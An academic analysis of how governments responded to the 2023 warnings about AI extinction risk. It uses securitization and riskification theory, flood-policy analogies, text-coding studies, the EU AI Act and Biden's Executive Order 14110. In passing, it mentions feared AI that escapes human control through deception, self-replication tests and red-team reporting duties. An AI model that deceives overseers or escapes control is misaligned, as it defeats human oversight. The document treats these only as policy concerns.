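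In May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, the University of Oxford (2024) announced a paper in *Science* in which 25 leading AI scientists argued that governments had made too little progress since the Bletchley summit. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, wanted governments to move from vague proposals to concrete commitments.

The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weak form. A leader of the European Union repeated the claim about extinction, while the United States and China agreed to a milder claim about catastrophic harm. This means the macrosecuritization only partly reached its second stage, in which states adopt both the claim and the demand. The fifth premise is the strongest, since neither the declaration nor the documents around it contain a joint exceptional measure.

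### National security as a rival or a first step

If the attempt stalled, Sears's theory suggests that it did so because leaders worried more about each other than about the technology. Gideon Futerman's 2024 forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* applies this idea to AI most fully, though it analyses a June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, rather than the events of 2023. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a matter of national security and that the United States must win the race to build it.

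Futerman counts words to show what Aschenbrenner wants to protect. "National security" occurs 31 times in *Situational Awareness* and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly describes the danger of AI to humanity. Aschenbrenner also speaks of the whole "free world", and Futerman accepts that his motive may be more universal than nationalist. But Futerman argues that in practice such appeals lead to the same policies as appeals to the nation alone, as they did during the Cold War.

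The essay then builds on Sears's contrast between staying ahead and shared restraint to explain how displacement happens. Once a government believes its survival depends on leading in AI, a moratorium looks like surrender and a shared international project looks like giving secrets to the enemy. The government may start racing even if nobody is racing against it.

Aschenbrenner replies that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. Futerman doubts that it would. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb effort had failed, and American officials later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The habits of mind that produce a lead also make it hard for a country to give up some of that lead by slowing down. Secrecy also changes who has influence, and Futerman notes that the atomic scientists who worried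 about safety lost their influence once the security establishment took over the subject.

The mechanism is plausible, but the essay relies heavily on Sears's historical cases. At one point Futerman used Sears's circular definition of failure to argue that national securitization is dangerous by definition. When a reader objected, Futerman conceded that the point was badly worded and that the real dispute is whether national securitization causes the failure or merely accompanies it.

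Futerman treats the events of 2023 mainly as a reason for hope. AI companies, Futerman argues, would find it harder than oil companies did to talk the public out of its fears, because their leaders had signed the extinction statement. A moratorium on the most advanced AI would also affect far fewer people than the end of fossil fuels. But Futerman does not count most existing work on AI safety, including technical standards and international reports, as securitization. By that standard, the report that came out of Bletchley was not a step towards completing the macrosecuritization.

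Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (who thank Futerman for comments) dispute the displacement thesis, arguing that national measures can be a step towards macrosecuritization. They use Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive links among security claims, where states fear the same thing, and negative links, where they fear each other. For example, a government worried that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon may order developers to restrict what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It acts for its own citizens, but people in other countries become safer too. Several governments might do the same because none wants private groups to have such weapons.

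Even rivalry can sometimes help, because if the US government makes American companies protect their models from Chinese theft, the models also become harder for criminals to steal. A government can direct its own agencies more easily than it can negotiate with other governments, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think it reasonable to start with national measures and cooperate later on whatever problems remain. They cite biological weapons, which states gave up for reasons of national security before they negotiated the 1972 convention.

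The biological weapons example only weakly supports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's argument. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly kept its own. American leaders also still had nuclear weapons, so they gave up little. AI could bring economic and military advantages that no government thinks it can do without. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves warn that national securitization may push states to militarise AI and spend more on racing, and that in an extreme case one country might attack another's data centres to stop it from getting too far ahead.

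Their best point is that what people identify as the threat matters more than the choice between nation and humanity. In a June 2026 commentary for RUSI, for example, a retiring member of the House of Lords argued that superintelligent AI would endanger humanity as well as Britain's sovereignty and national security. According to an article in The Spectator Australia by the campaign group ControlAI, more than a hundred British parliamentarians have backed a statement describing it as "a national and global security threat". Here the technology itself endangers the nation, so protecting the nation does not require beating anyone. Futerman makes a similar exception for cases where people see AI itself as the threat, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to.

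The American debate of 2025 is less encouraging. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how AI companies adopted the language of national security when the government asked for their views on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, urged a plan to strengthen American national security. The paper argues that this framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, and makes the case against regulation almost irresistible. This is Futerman's mechanism, set off here by companies rather than by military or intelligence officials.

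*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), co-written by Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, is a harder case. It recommends viewing AI through "a national security lens", but its aim is partly restraint. States would deter each other's most destabilising AI projects with espionage and the threat of sabotage, and would keep advanced chips away from rogue actors. If this worked, it might slow the race without any agreement about a threat to humanity. But each government would hold back for fear of the others, so the macrosecuritization of 2023 would remain incomplete. The result would look more like the Cold War, with the same chance of a fatal misjudgement.

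Rivalry can also become an argument for cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who places AI at the forefront of the fiercest great-power rivalry in history. But it warns that if the superpowers do not work together, AI may win the race and humanity lose. The paper's focus on rivalry has not displaced its concern for humanity, because the race is the reason for that concern.

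The evidence of displacement in 2023 is mixed. On 17 October the United States tightened its limits on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and two weeks later both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. American officials were treating China as both a rival and a partner. This dual approach is enough to explain why Bletchley produced no joint restraint, but it does not amount to rejecting the claim that AI threatens humanity.

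### Objections

Scientists and chief executives can make a macrosecuritizing claim even though they are not great powers. The objection that only great powers can macrosecuritize confuses making a claim with getting it accepted. Any history of the atomic plan would include Niels Bohr, though he too lacked the standing of a great power in 1944. On Buzan and Wæver's account, a macrosecuritization can exist with only a small following.

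The objection does damage the fourth premise, because the argument depends more on the American and Chinese governments than on the EU. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) finds that many American policymakers and experts acknowledge the possibility of extreme harm, and quotes one who speaks of a possible threat "to humanity as a whole". But the four senators in its sample, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, wrote about biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and individual opinions do not commit a state. Likewise, four of the scientists who signed at Ditchley held posts at leading Chinese institutions, which shows that the claim could win support in both countries, but not that the Chinese government had accepted it.

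Another objection is that the extinction statement speaks of "mitigating" a risk, which means making it smaller or less harmful, as insurers and safety engineers do. Hollande did not describe his aim against the Islamic State group in this way. The objection is strong against the statement taken alone, which offers neither a point of no return nor a way out. But people who speak of mitigating the risk of nuclear war still regard nuclear war as a threat to survival, and the signatories chose that comparison. The objection is much weaker against the pause letter, whose signatories wanted governments to stop the companies if necessary, and against the Ditchley statement, which combines risk language with compulsory shutdown. A supporter of the argument should therefore rest it on those two texts and treat the extinction statement as publicity for them. The drawback is that governments mostly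 quoted the extinction statement.

The most damaging objection is that almost any disappointing campaign can be called incomplete. Even if governments do nothing for thirty years, supporters of this classification can still say that the decisive step lies ahead, so no evidence could count against it. *High vs. Low AGI* gives them a respectable reason to wait. It expects commercial AI to become easier to securitize as its capabilities approach those of a civilisation-changing technology, so a claim that stalled in 2023 might succeed later.

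The argument is testable only if it names the missing step and a date. To complete the macrosecuritization, the United States and China would have to accept a common limit on the most powerful AI systems and make it binding on their own developers. A report, a joint test or another summit would not count.

The date is harder to set, and the warnings are little help. The six months in the pause letter would have ended in September 2023, but that was the length of the proposed halt, not a deadline for starting it. Two earlier cases can serve as rough guides. The plan to control atomic energy was effectively dead about a year after Western leaders first called for it, and the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention took about four years. Counting from Bletchley, the first period ended around the end of 2024 and the second runs until late 2027.

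In 2025, soon after the earlier date, Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit, the third in the series. This did not plainly reject the claim made in 2023, because the statement concerned inclusive and sustainable AI. Both countries then renamed their AI safety institutes, and Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, argues that the two bodies now look only at security risks, such as attacks by malicious actors. The attempt should nevertheless no longer be called incomplete on the atomic timetable. It can still be called incomplete on the biological one until late 2027, but not after that if Washington and Beijing still have no common limit.

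## Riskification and how it differs from naming a threat

The lack of a limit on the most powerful AI systems counts against the warnings of 2023 only if the speakers were naming a threat, because naming a threat is how people ask for exceptional measures. A government that treats AI as a risk may begin decades of cautious regulation without ever declaring an emergency. In Olaf Corry's theory of riskification, this would be a different kind of politics, not an incomplete securitization.

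Corry (2012) wrote *Securitisation and 'riskification'* in response to writers who thought that risk had become the new security. They argued that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against dangers that were hypothetical or too small to threaten anyone's survival. This would be a large change in security politics, but the Copenhagen School's theory barely reflected it. Corry answered that risk politics comes from a separate speech act with its own rules and is not a kind of securitization.

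### Direct causes and conditions

The rules distinguish between two kinds of cause. A threat is a direct cause of harm, while a risk, in Corry's sense, is a constitutive cause, meaning a condition that makes harm possible. An arsonist, for example, is a direct cause of a fire. Closely packed wooden houses don't start fires, but they make it possible for one fire to burn down a city. A council that fears arsonists will hire guards and look for suspects, but if it is worried about the wooden houses, it will rewrite its building rules and enforce them for as long as the city stands.

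Corry's use of "risk" differs from the everyday one, in which a risk is a danger with a probability attached. In Corry's terms, arson remains a threat even if it is very unlikely.

Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, explain that securitization defends a valued object against something outside it that nobody can govern, whereas riskification tries to govern "the conditions of possibility for harm". Many of these conditions lie inside the object, so the object itself has to change. Corry writes of "programmes for permanent changes" that make it less vulnerable and easier to govern. Stationing soldiers on a border leaves the country much as it was, but a climate adaptation programme alters where people live and how they build. Such a programme also has no obvious end, so long-term planning replaces emergency action. The justification for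 riskification is the precautionary principle, that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it.

Corry does not say who riskifies. Morsut and Engen assume that it is whoever draws up the plans and has the power to make precaution legitimate. This leaves a practical problem, because a securitizing move usually has a speaker and a date, while riskification may come out of technical committees without any memorable speech. *Variations of riskification* (Barquet, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks at the people involved, their words and their policy tools, such as risk models and the monitoring of vulnerable places.

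Barquet and colleagues studied how four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were adapting to climate change, mainly to flooding. Riskification took a different form in each city, but in all four it turned climate change into a technical matter and pushed wider social questions aside. They also suspect that the lack of urgency held back more innovative plans. Anyone who hoped that AI warnings would lead to calm, expert management should expect similar drawbacks.

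### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) proposed a scheme that compares threats, risks and ordinary politics on three points. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for their study of AI, and the table below paraphrases their version. Much of the risk column comes from Corry, since Morsut and Engen report Corry's definition in nearly the same words.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
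|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the problem | Something will directly harm a valued object and may destroy it | Certain conditions could lead to harm to an object that people can govern | The object is something that people can measure, adapt and change |
| What action they call for | Defending the object against an outside danger | Governing the object better and making it more resilient | Getting the most benefit by weighing the object against other goods |
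| What the description justifies | Exceptional measures for the sake of survival, such as secrecy | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs with other goods |

The boundary between risk and ordinary politics is harder to see than the one between risk and threat. Risk politics and ordinary politics both treat the object as governable, and governments manage risks every day without anyone thinking of security. Barquet and colleagues point out that earlier research also paid less attention to this boundary.

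In the scheme, the difference is the safety margin. Suppose a higher dike would cost 40 million euros and engineers expect it to prevent 30 million euros of damage. In ordinary politics, the council rejects the dike because the money would do more good elsewhere. A precautionary council may build it anyway, because the estimate could be wrong and the worst flood would ruin the town. A council that will build only if the engineers raise their estimate above 40 million is weighing costs against benefits, even if its members often use the word "risk".

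Calculating probabilities is poor evidence of riskification. Barquet and colleagues describe risk thinking as a drive to assign probabilities to known dangers and control them, but any insurer does the same. Better evidence would be a decision that imposed a greater burden than the calculation justified.

### A river described twice

Floods are a hard case for Corry's distinction because the water comes from outside and kills people directly. In early 1995 the Rhine and the Meuse rose so high that the Dutch authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. Parliament then passed an emergency law that let engineers strengthen the dikes without many of the usual planning procedures. The Dutch treated the rivers as an external threat that justified suspending normal rules.

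In the following decade the Dutch government adopted the Room for the River programme. Engineers moved dikes back, lowered flood plains and gave up some land to the water. Officials now attributed the problem to how little space the country had left for the river, though the river itself had not changed. Petersson, a sociologist who studies European flood policy, draws a similar contrast between flood control, which aims for a clear line between wet and dry, and the newer idea of making space for water.

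The distinction works well for the two descriptions, since the same water counts as a threat or a risk depending on where speakers locate the cause. It is harder to apply to measures. A dike keeps an invader out and also makes a town less vulnerable, so it fits either description. If the council weighs it against a new school, it is also part of ordinary politics. Classifying a case therefore requires knowing the reasons governments gave and the procedures they followed, as well as what they built or enacted. In 1995 the suspension of planning rules was better evidence of threat politics than the dikes were.

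The Dutch case also shows that riskification can follow a successful securitization. Parliament accepted the emergency and passed the exceptional law before the government turned to land use. A sudden disaster can also move an issue towards riskification without producing threat politics first. Englund and Barquet (2023), in *Threatification, riskification, or normal politics*, studied Swedish climate adaptation policy from 2005 to 2022 and found that extreme weather in 2005 moved adaptation from a non-political issue towards riskification.

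### When the risk is extinction

The phrase "existential risk" blurs the distinction between risk and threat. Hobson and Corry quote Nick Bostrom's definition, in which such risks may "threaten the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently destroy its potential. Bostrom defines a risk by what it threatens, while other writers in the field mean the chance that some terrible event will happen. Hobson and Corry object that both usages replace threat with risk, although a threat is direct and looming while a risk can be uncertain and distant.

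Extinction does not fit neatly into the scheme's first two columns. The writers Corry answered had associated risk with dangers that were hypothetical and less than existential. Extinction caused by AI was hypothetical in 2023, but it is an existential danger. Morsut and Engen summarize a threat as having a clearly defined source and time frame and calling for urgent action, whereas a risk may come from many sources at an uncertain date. Many warnings about extinction describe the stakes of a threat, but are as vague about sources and dates as talk of risk usually is.

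The word "risk" alone is therefore not enough to classify a warning as riskification. One person may fear that a superintelligent system will pursue its own goals and kill everyone, which is a direct cause of harm. Another may fear that competing companies will integrate systems that nobody understands into power grids and armies, which is a set of conditions. Both would call their worry an existential risk from AI, and both could have signed the extinction statement of May 2023, which specifies no cause. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells could call the statement threat-based only because of its stakes and apparent urgency.

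Corry's causal test has another problem when applied to AI. In 2023 nobody had built a system that could wipe out humanity, so any preventive policy had to act on the conditions under which someone might build one. If that were enough for riskification, even a worldwide ban on AI research would count. The test therefore has to be combined with the last row of the table, which covers what the description justifies.

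### An alternative to securitization or a form of it

Corry treats riskification as separate from securitization partly to keep the older concept precise. If every cautious rule counted as a mild securitization, food hygiene and aircraft certification would be security issues, and extraordinary measures would no longer distinguish security from other politics.

Other scholars prefer a wider category. *The securitisation of climate change* (Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann 2016) compares climate politics in the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey. It sorts forms of securitization by referent object (a territory, individuals or the planet) and by whether they have a security or a risk dimension, which gives six combinations. A warning that careless use of AI could end humanity would fall under planetary risk. Barquet and colleagues follow Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann in placing cases on a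 scale that runs from ordinary policymaking through degrees of riskification to classical securitization.

The "risk-based securitization" of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also belongs to this wider category. They cite Corry in describing it, although Corry separated risk politics from securitization.

The wider category is useful because it covers cases that someone looking only for declared emergencies would miss. Barquet and colleagues consider riskification as worrying as classical securitization, because officials who see danger everywhere may try to control whole populations, possibly through technical procedures that voters hardly notice. Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, cites research on Frontex, the European Union's border agency, that links risk language to avoiding an open securitization of the border while gradually normalizing the issue.

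There is also a political motive. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013), a working paper from Tübingen, looks for ways to speak of climate security without lending support to the military. Risk language is an obvious candidate, but only if it counts as security language.

Whether riskification is separate from securitization or a mild form of it changes the verdict on the AI warnings. Suppose governments had responded with permanent licences and wide safety margins, but no emergency measures. For Corry, they would have riskified AI, not securitized it. Under a strict definition of securitization, which requires extraordinary measures, the warnings would have failed, even though the people who issued them might be delighted with the result. Under a wider definition, the same licences would count as mild securitization, so the warnings would have partly succeeded. The two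 views would agree only if governments had simply balanced safety against growth, which is ordinary politics under both.

Corry's separation is more useful for classifying the warnings of 2023. With the wider category, a single cautious regulation is enough to show that AI became a security issue, and hardly any government response could show that it had not. The scale works better for describing a government that mixes emergency powers, precaution and bargaining.

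*Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) argues that everyday risk management depends on macrosecuritizations for its legitimacy, much as the Christian clergy once depended on images of the apocalypse. In climate politics, apocalyptic images rarely lead to exceptional measures and mostly advance risk management. If AI follows the same pattern, an extinction warning that ends in a new regulatory office has not fallen short, because it made the office acceptable. But governments also set up such offices for food and aircraft without apocalyptic warnings, so the fact that a warning came first does not show that it was necessary.

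### Precaution without a ceiling

The most serious objection to Corry's distinction is that precaution against a catastrophe can justify measures as drastic as those justified by any threat. The larger the possible loss, the wider the safety margin people will accept, and extinction is the largest loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to eight million, without counting future generations or adding a margin for uncertainty. A government could use this reasoning to justify monitoring every laboratory on Earth without naming an enemy.

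Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis comes close to this, since Hobson and Corry read it as a call for exceptional measures against the conditions that make an existential threat possible. Under the scheme, those conditions are a risk, but exceptional measures are a response to a threat.

COVID lockdowns raise the same problem. Morsut and Engen use them as an example of precaution because the authorities explained them openly and people saw them as legitimate. But many governments imposed them under emergency powers, and ordering people to stay at home for months was at least as exceptional as what France did after the attacks of November 2015. Openness cannot distinguish the lockdowns from the French measures, since Hollande also explained his measures in public and got parliament's approval.

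Corry acknowledged in 2012 that riskification had its own dangers as well as advantages. In their 2023 essay, Corry and Hobson went further, warning that bringing distant risks into security politics could lead to "a deeper and wider securitisation than anyone would originally have wished for".

Corry could add that the distinction depends on a measure's logic, not its severity. An exceptional measure suspends a rule for the sake of survival, and people expect the rule to return, whereas a precautionary measure creates a new rule that may be harsh but is meant to last. On this reading, a permanent ban on the largest AI systems, passed by a legislature after open debate, would be a drastic case of riskification. A decree seizing one company's data centre would be securitization, even though it affected far fewer people.

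This reply works for the ban and the decree, but not for permanent surveillance that suspends ordinary liberties. The 2023 essay itself treats such cases as a spread of securitization, which brings Corry closer to Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann than the 2012 article did. The pause letter of March 2023 is also mixed. Its call for a temporary halt fits a threat text, but its signatories also wanted regulators and audits that would outlast the halt, which fits a risk text.

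## The argument that governments turned the warnings into risk management

The argument for riskification starts from two measures that governments had taken by early November 2023. President Biden had told AI companies to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain had founded an institute to run tests of its own. Governments accepted that advanced AI could be very dangerous, but they described the danger as a risk they could manage and responded with testing, reporting and new bodies of experts. They did not order the halt that the pause letter had asked for, prohibit the most powerful systems or declare an emergency over them. On this reading, governments turned the warnings into risk management, so the warnings do not count as a failed attempt at macrosecuritization.

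Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come closest to this argument when they explain how risk-based securitization arises. In their account, administrative bodies treat an extraordinary concern as a matter of everyday management, officials who believe in administration see AI as something to oversee rather than as an existential threat, and it is easy to address a new concern with existing regulatory tools.

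Corry's concept also requires precaution, so the argument holds only if the measures were more cautious than ordinary policy would have been. The word "turned" also implies a change. If governments were already treating AI as a risk before March 2023, the warnings may only have given them another reason to continue.

The Bletchley summit is good evidence that governments saw the danger as manageable. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023), published five days before the summit, said delegates would discuss "how best to manage the risks from frontier AI". It listed loss of control, the fear behind many of the extinction warnings, as one example of these risks, alongside misuse and societal harms.

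In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank found the delegates "relatively sanguine" about handling unexpected capabilities through testing and evaluation. He also quotes the view at the summit that current systems "do not present an existential risk". That view was not an official position of the governments present. Britain published the summaries of the first day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023), as the summit's chair and not as a statement of its own policy.

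In London on the same day, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, suggested that when a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan, that is "existential for him". This was a fair point about neglected harms, but she used "existential" in a sense unrelated to the survival of humanity.

### Counting the language of risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells supply most of the textual evidence. Their corpus contains 25 American texts. The press articles come from CNN and the *New York Times*, and the government texts come from a search of departmental websites for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They kept texts that contradicted each other so that the selection would not favour one hypothesis. But because they searched for government documents about security and risk, the corpus cannot show how common such language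 was in American policy as a whole.

They used the text-analysis program Atlas.ti to tag passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat" and "adversary". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial round of reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and how often two codes occurred together. "Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 taggings, while "risk" had 1,135 and "threat" had 383.

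The pairs of codes are more informative than the totals. "Risk" is about three times as common as "threat" in the whole corpus, but "regulation" occurs in the same passage as "risk" 66 times and as "threat" only seven times, a ratio of more than nine to one. "Militarization" occurs with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times. "Adversary" occurs 18 times with "militarization" and only once with "regulation".

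Biden's executive order of October 2023 is their main example of risk language in government. "Risk" makes up 42.24% of the taggings in the order, "regulation" 20.32% and "militarization" 1.60%. They compare it with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. In that report "militarization" makes up 10.67% and "regulation" only 3.34%, and China comes up 696 times. The share for "militarization" is higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress.

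Most of the scientists and technical experts wrote about humanity, while government texts dealt mainly with the nation. The extinction statement, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class as threat-based, focused on humanity, as did the Dialogues' statements from Ditchley and later Beijing and Venice, which they class as risk-based. The Dialogues' statements repeatedly call the risk "catastrophic", which gives them an urgency that the two researchers did not find in domestic government documents. Exceptions to the focus on humanity included Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a policy programme by conservative think tanks that also treated China as a rival.

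Experts spoke of extinction and the White House responded in terms of risk and regulation, which appears to fit the pattern the argument predicts. However, the numbers are weaker evidence than they look.

"Risk" belongs to both of the patterns that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe. Their threat-based pattern combines "security", "risk" and "threat" with "adversary" and "militarization", so the 42.24% does little to separate the two. The figures for regulation and militarization separate them better, but they mainly show that the order was not about war. Ordinary politics also consists of regulation, and precaution differs from it in having a safety margin, which a count of these codes cannot measure. The counts also cannot show intent, because an official who feared extinction and one who thought the idea absurd could have written the same sentence about mitigating risks.

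The comparison with the commission's report has a different problem, because the two documents differ in institution and purpose as well as year. Congress set up the commission to study AI and national security, so it would probably have written about rivals and armed forces in 2023 too. A better test would compare documents that the same office issued before and after the warnings. The corpus includes two of Donald Trump's executive orders. In the 2019 order, Trump was concerned with protecting America's lead in AI. In the 2020 order, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, he tended to frame security in terms of indirect consequences, much as Biden did later. They suggest that the party in power might explain some of the difference between threat and risk language, but call the evidence inconclusive. The 2020 order also suggests that the White House could write about AI in terms of indirect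 consequences before any of the famous warnings.

Most of the corpus does not come from 2023. Only about a third of the texts named in the article's results do, and Biden's order is the only government text among them. The study shows that two ways of talking about AI existed in the United States between 2019 and 2024, but it cannot show that one replaced the other in 2023.

### One word, three objects

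It is also unclear whether governments mean the same thing by "risk". Guo and Zhang investigated this using official texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Their program moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Common words often meet by accident, so Guo and Zhang corrected for this with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

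NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together. If two terms each occur in 10% of windows and occur together in 5%, their score is about 0.54.

Guo and Zhang linked terms with high enough scores into a network for each government, making an exception to keep basic words such as "AI" and "safety" connected. They then measured each term's position in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to, and they used it to identify what a government sees as the central problem. Eigenvector centrality is high for terms whose neighbours are well connected, and they used it to identify the mechanisms through which a government acts.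 The table gives some of the highest scores.

| | Best-connected terms (degree) | Centre of the machinery (eigenvector) | Closest to "safety" (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk 0.367, AI system 0.327 | conformity assessment 0.455, notified body 0.451 | health 0.517, security 0.319 |
| United States | risk 0.388, AI 0.367, right 0.367 | education 0.437, employment 0.401, finance 0.401 | robustness 0.383, reliability 0.342 |
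| China | *anquan* 0.286, AI 0.245 | generated content 0.484, labelling 0.460 | stability 0.242, evaluation 0.226 |

The European terms come from product law. A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets legal requirements, and a notified body is an organisation that carries out such checks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same terms for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable in each sector, and China treats it as a service whose output must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the governments' institutions deal with different things, so adjusting technical standards cannot bring them into line. Officials from all three could therefore endorse a paragraph about safety at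 Bletchley while working on unrelated problems at home.

This only partly supports the riskification argument. "Risk" is central in the American texts, and "high risk" is central in the European ones. But neither "humanity" nor "extinction" is among the leading terms that Guo and Zhang list for any of the three governments. If governments did turn the warnings into risk management, they left out most of the danger the warnings described. China also fits the argument less well than the other two, because "threat" is among the 20 terms closest to *anquan* in the Chinese texts but not among the 20 closest to "safety" in the American ones.

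Some of the scores rest on very little data. The degree scores fit networks of 50 terms, so "risk" leads the American network with 19 links, while "AI" and "right" have 18 each. "Finance" is near the centre of the American network although it occurs only six times in the texts, perhaps because it appears in lists of sectors alongside education and employment. The finding that American rules are spread across sectors is still plausible, but the exact ranking of terms should not be given much weight.

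Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts show how rules are supposed to work, which may differ from what officials do. A bigger obstacle to showing a shift is that their texts begin in 2023, so there is no earlier network to compare with the later ones.

### Europe's older habit

The European evidence goes back further, and it is awkward for the argument. Lingevičius applied Corry's concept to the EU's AI policy from 2018 to 2024, using official documents and interviews. The policy fits the concept closely. It aims to protect fundamental rights and democracy, and it addresses conditions that could lead to harm through a long-term programme of rules and assessments. Lingevičius found no demand for extraordinary measures. The EU sorts uses of AI into four levels, from minimal risk, which it leaves alone, to unacceptable risk, which it bans.

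This comes close to showing that the EU riskified AI, but the EU did so before the warnings. European officials had been classifying AI by risk for about three years when the pause letter came out. In 2019 a German government commission on data ethics proposed a pyramid with five levels of possible harm. The European Commission cited that proposal in a policy paper the next year, and in April 2021 it proposed the AI Act on a similar basis. A member of the EU's expert group on AI told Lingevičius that the German work had been the "major baseline" for the law. The EU had also long used risk-based rules in other fields, including food safety and flood management.

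The AI Act was also a response to different fears from those in the 2023 warnings. A Commission official told Lingevičius that the drafters "did not include hypothetical things at this stage" and might add them in later revisions. In 2021 extinction was a highly hypothetical danger. Other officials said they had chosen the risk-based approach partly to keep European companies competitive, which is the kind of trade-off that defines ordinary politics. The Act strictly bans some uses, such as social scoring, but the bans do not cover the systems that worried Hinton and Bengio.

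The law did change in one respect in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, those with what the law calls "systemic risk". The 2021 proposal had no such category. Guo and Zhang count 132 uses of "systemic risk" in their European texts, so it became a substantial part of the policy. The warnings may well have helped bring this about. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and an AI law that did not cover it would have looked out of date even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

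### Reports under a Korean War law

The American measures are newer, but they also had a predecessor. In January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Biden told officials in his executive order to build on that framework, so the order's heavy use of "risk" continued work that was already under way.

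Most of the order consists of instructions to federal agencies, so AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. The important exception is the reporting duties for companies. The official text, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), directs the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from those that develop "dual-use foundation models", broad AI models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health.

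The companies had to describe their training plans, including how they protected the training from attack. They had to state who owned the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

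Until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A cluster counted as large if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a training run would reach the general threshold in less than 12 days.

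The order addressed more of the scientists' concern than its general language suggests. One of the three dangers in its definition of a dual-use model is that the model might escape human control through deception, and companies had to report any tests they had run for self-replication. But the order refers mainly to national security, while the scientists spoke of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite this focus on national security as one way the order presents AI as more than a normal policy matter. They also count urgency as a sign of threat language, and Biden wrote that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI.

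The legal basis makes the reporting duties look exceptional. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the government could direct industry during the Korean War. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that Biden stretched the act too far. Its main tools let a president put defence contracts first and expand the production of essential goods, and collecting test results from software companies does neither. Mehra thinks the duties probably rested on a clause that allows the president to demand information needed to administer the act or to study an industry's capabilities.

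If Mehra is right, Biden bypassed the normal rule that Congress decides what companies must disclose, and bypassing normal rules is a mark of threat politics. But presidents of both parties have long used the Defense Production Act, a wartime law, for more than emergencies. Gerald Ford used it to speed up an oil pipeline in Alaska, Trump used it in 2020 to keep meat-processing plants open, and Biden used it in 2022 during a shortage of baby formula. Mehra criticizes the last two uses as well. Because presidents use the act so broadly, Biden's use of it for AI is poor evidence that he saw AI as a threat to survival.

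Mehra's other complaint is that the act is for concrete crises, whereas Biden used it against a speculative future threat, to reduce dangers before they materialised. This complaint is more useful to the argument because it describes Biden's use of the act in terms close to a definition of precaution.

The same part of the order complicates the claim that governments avoided emergency powers. After setting domestic reporting duties, it covers cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring these companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. He declared no new emergency over AI, but he invoked the national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015, and authorised the department to use emergency economic powers. The section therefore treats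 American developers as a source of risk, and foreign customers as a possible threat because they are outsiders who might do deliberate harm.

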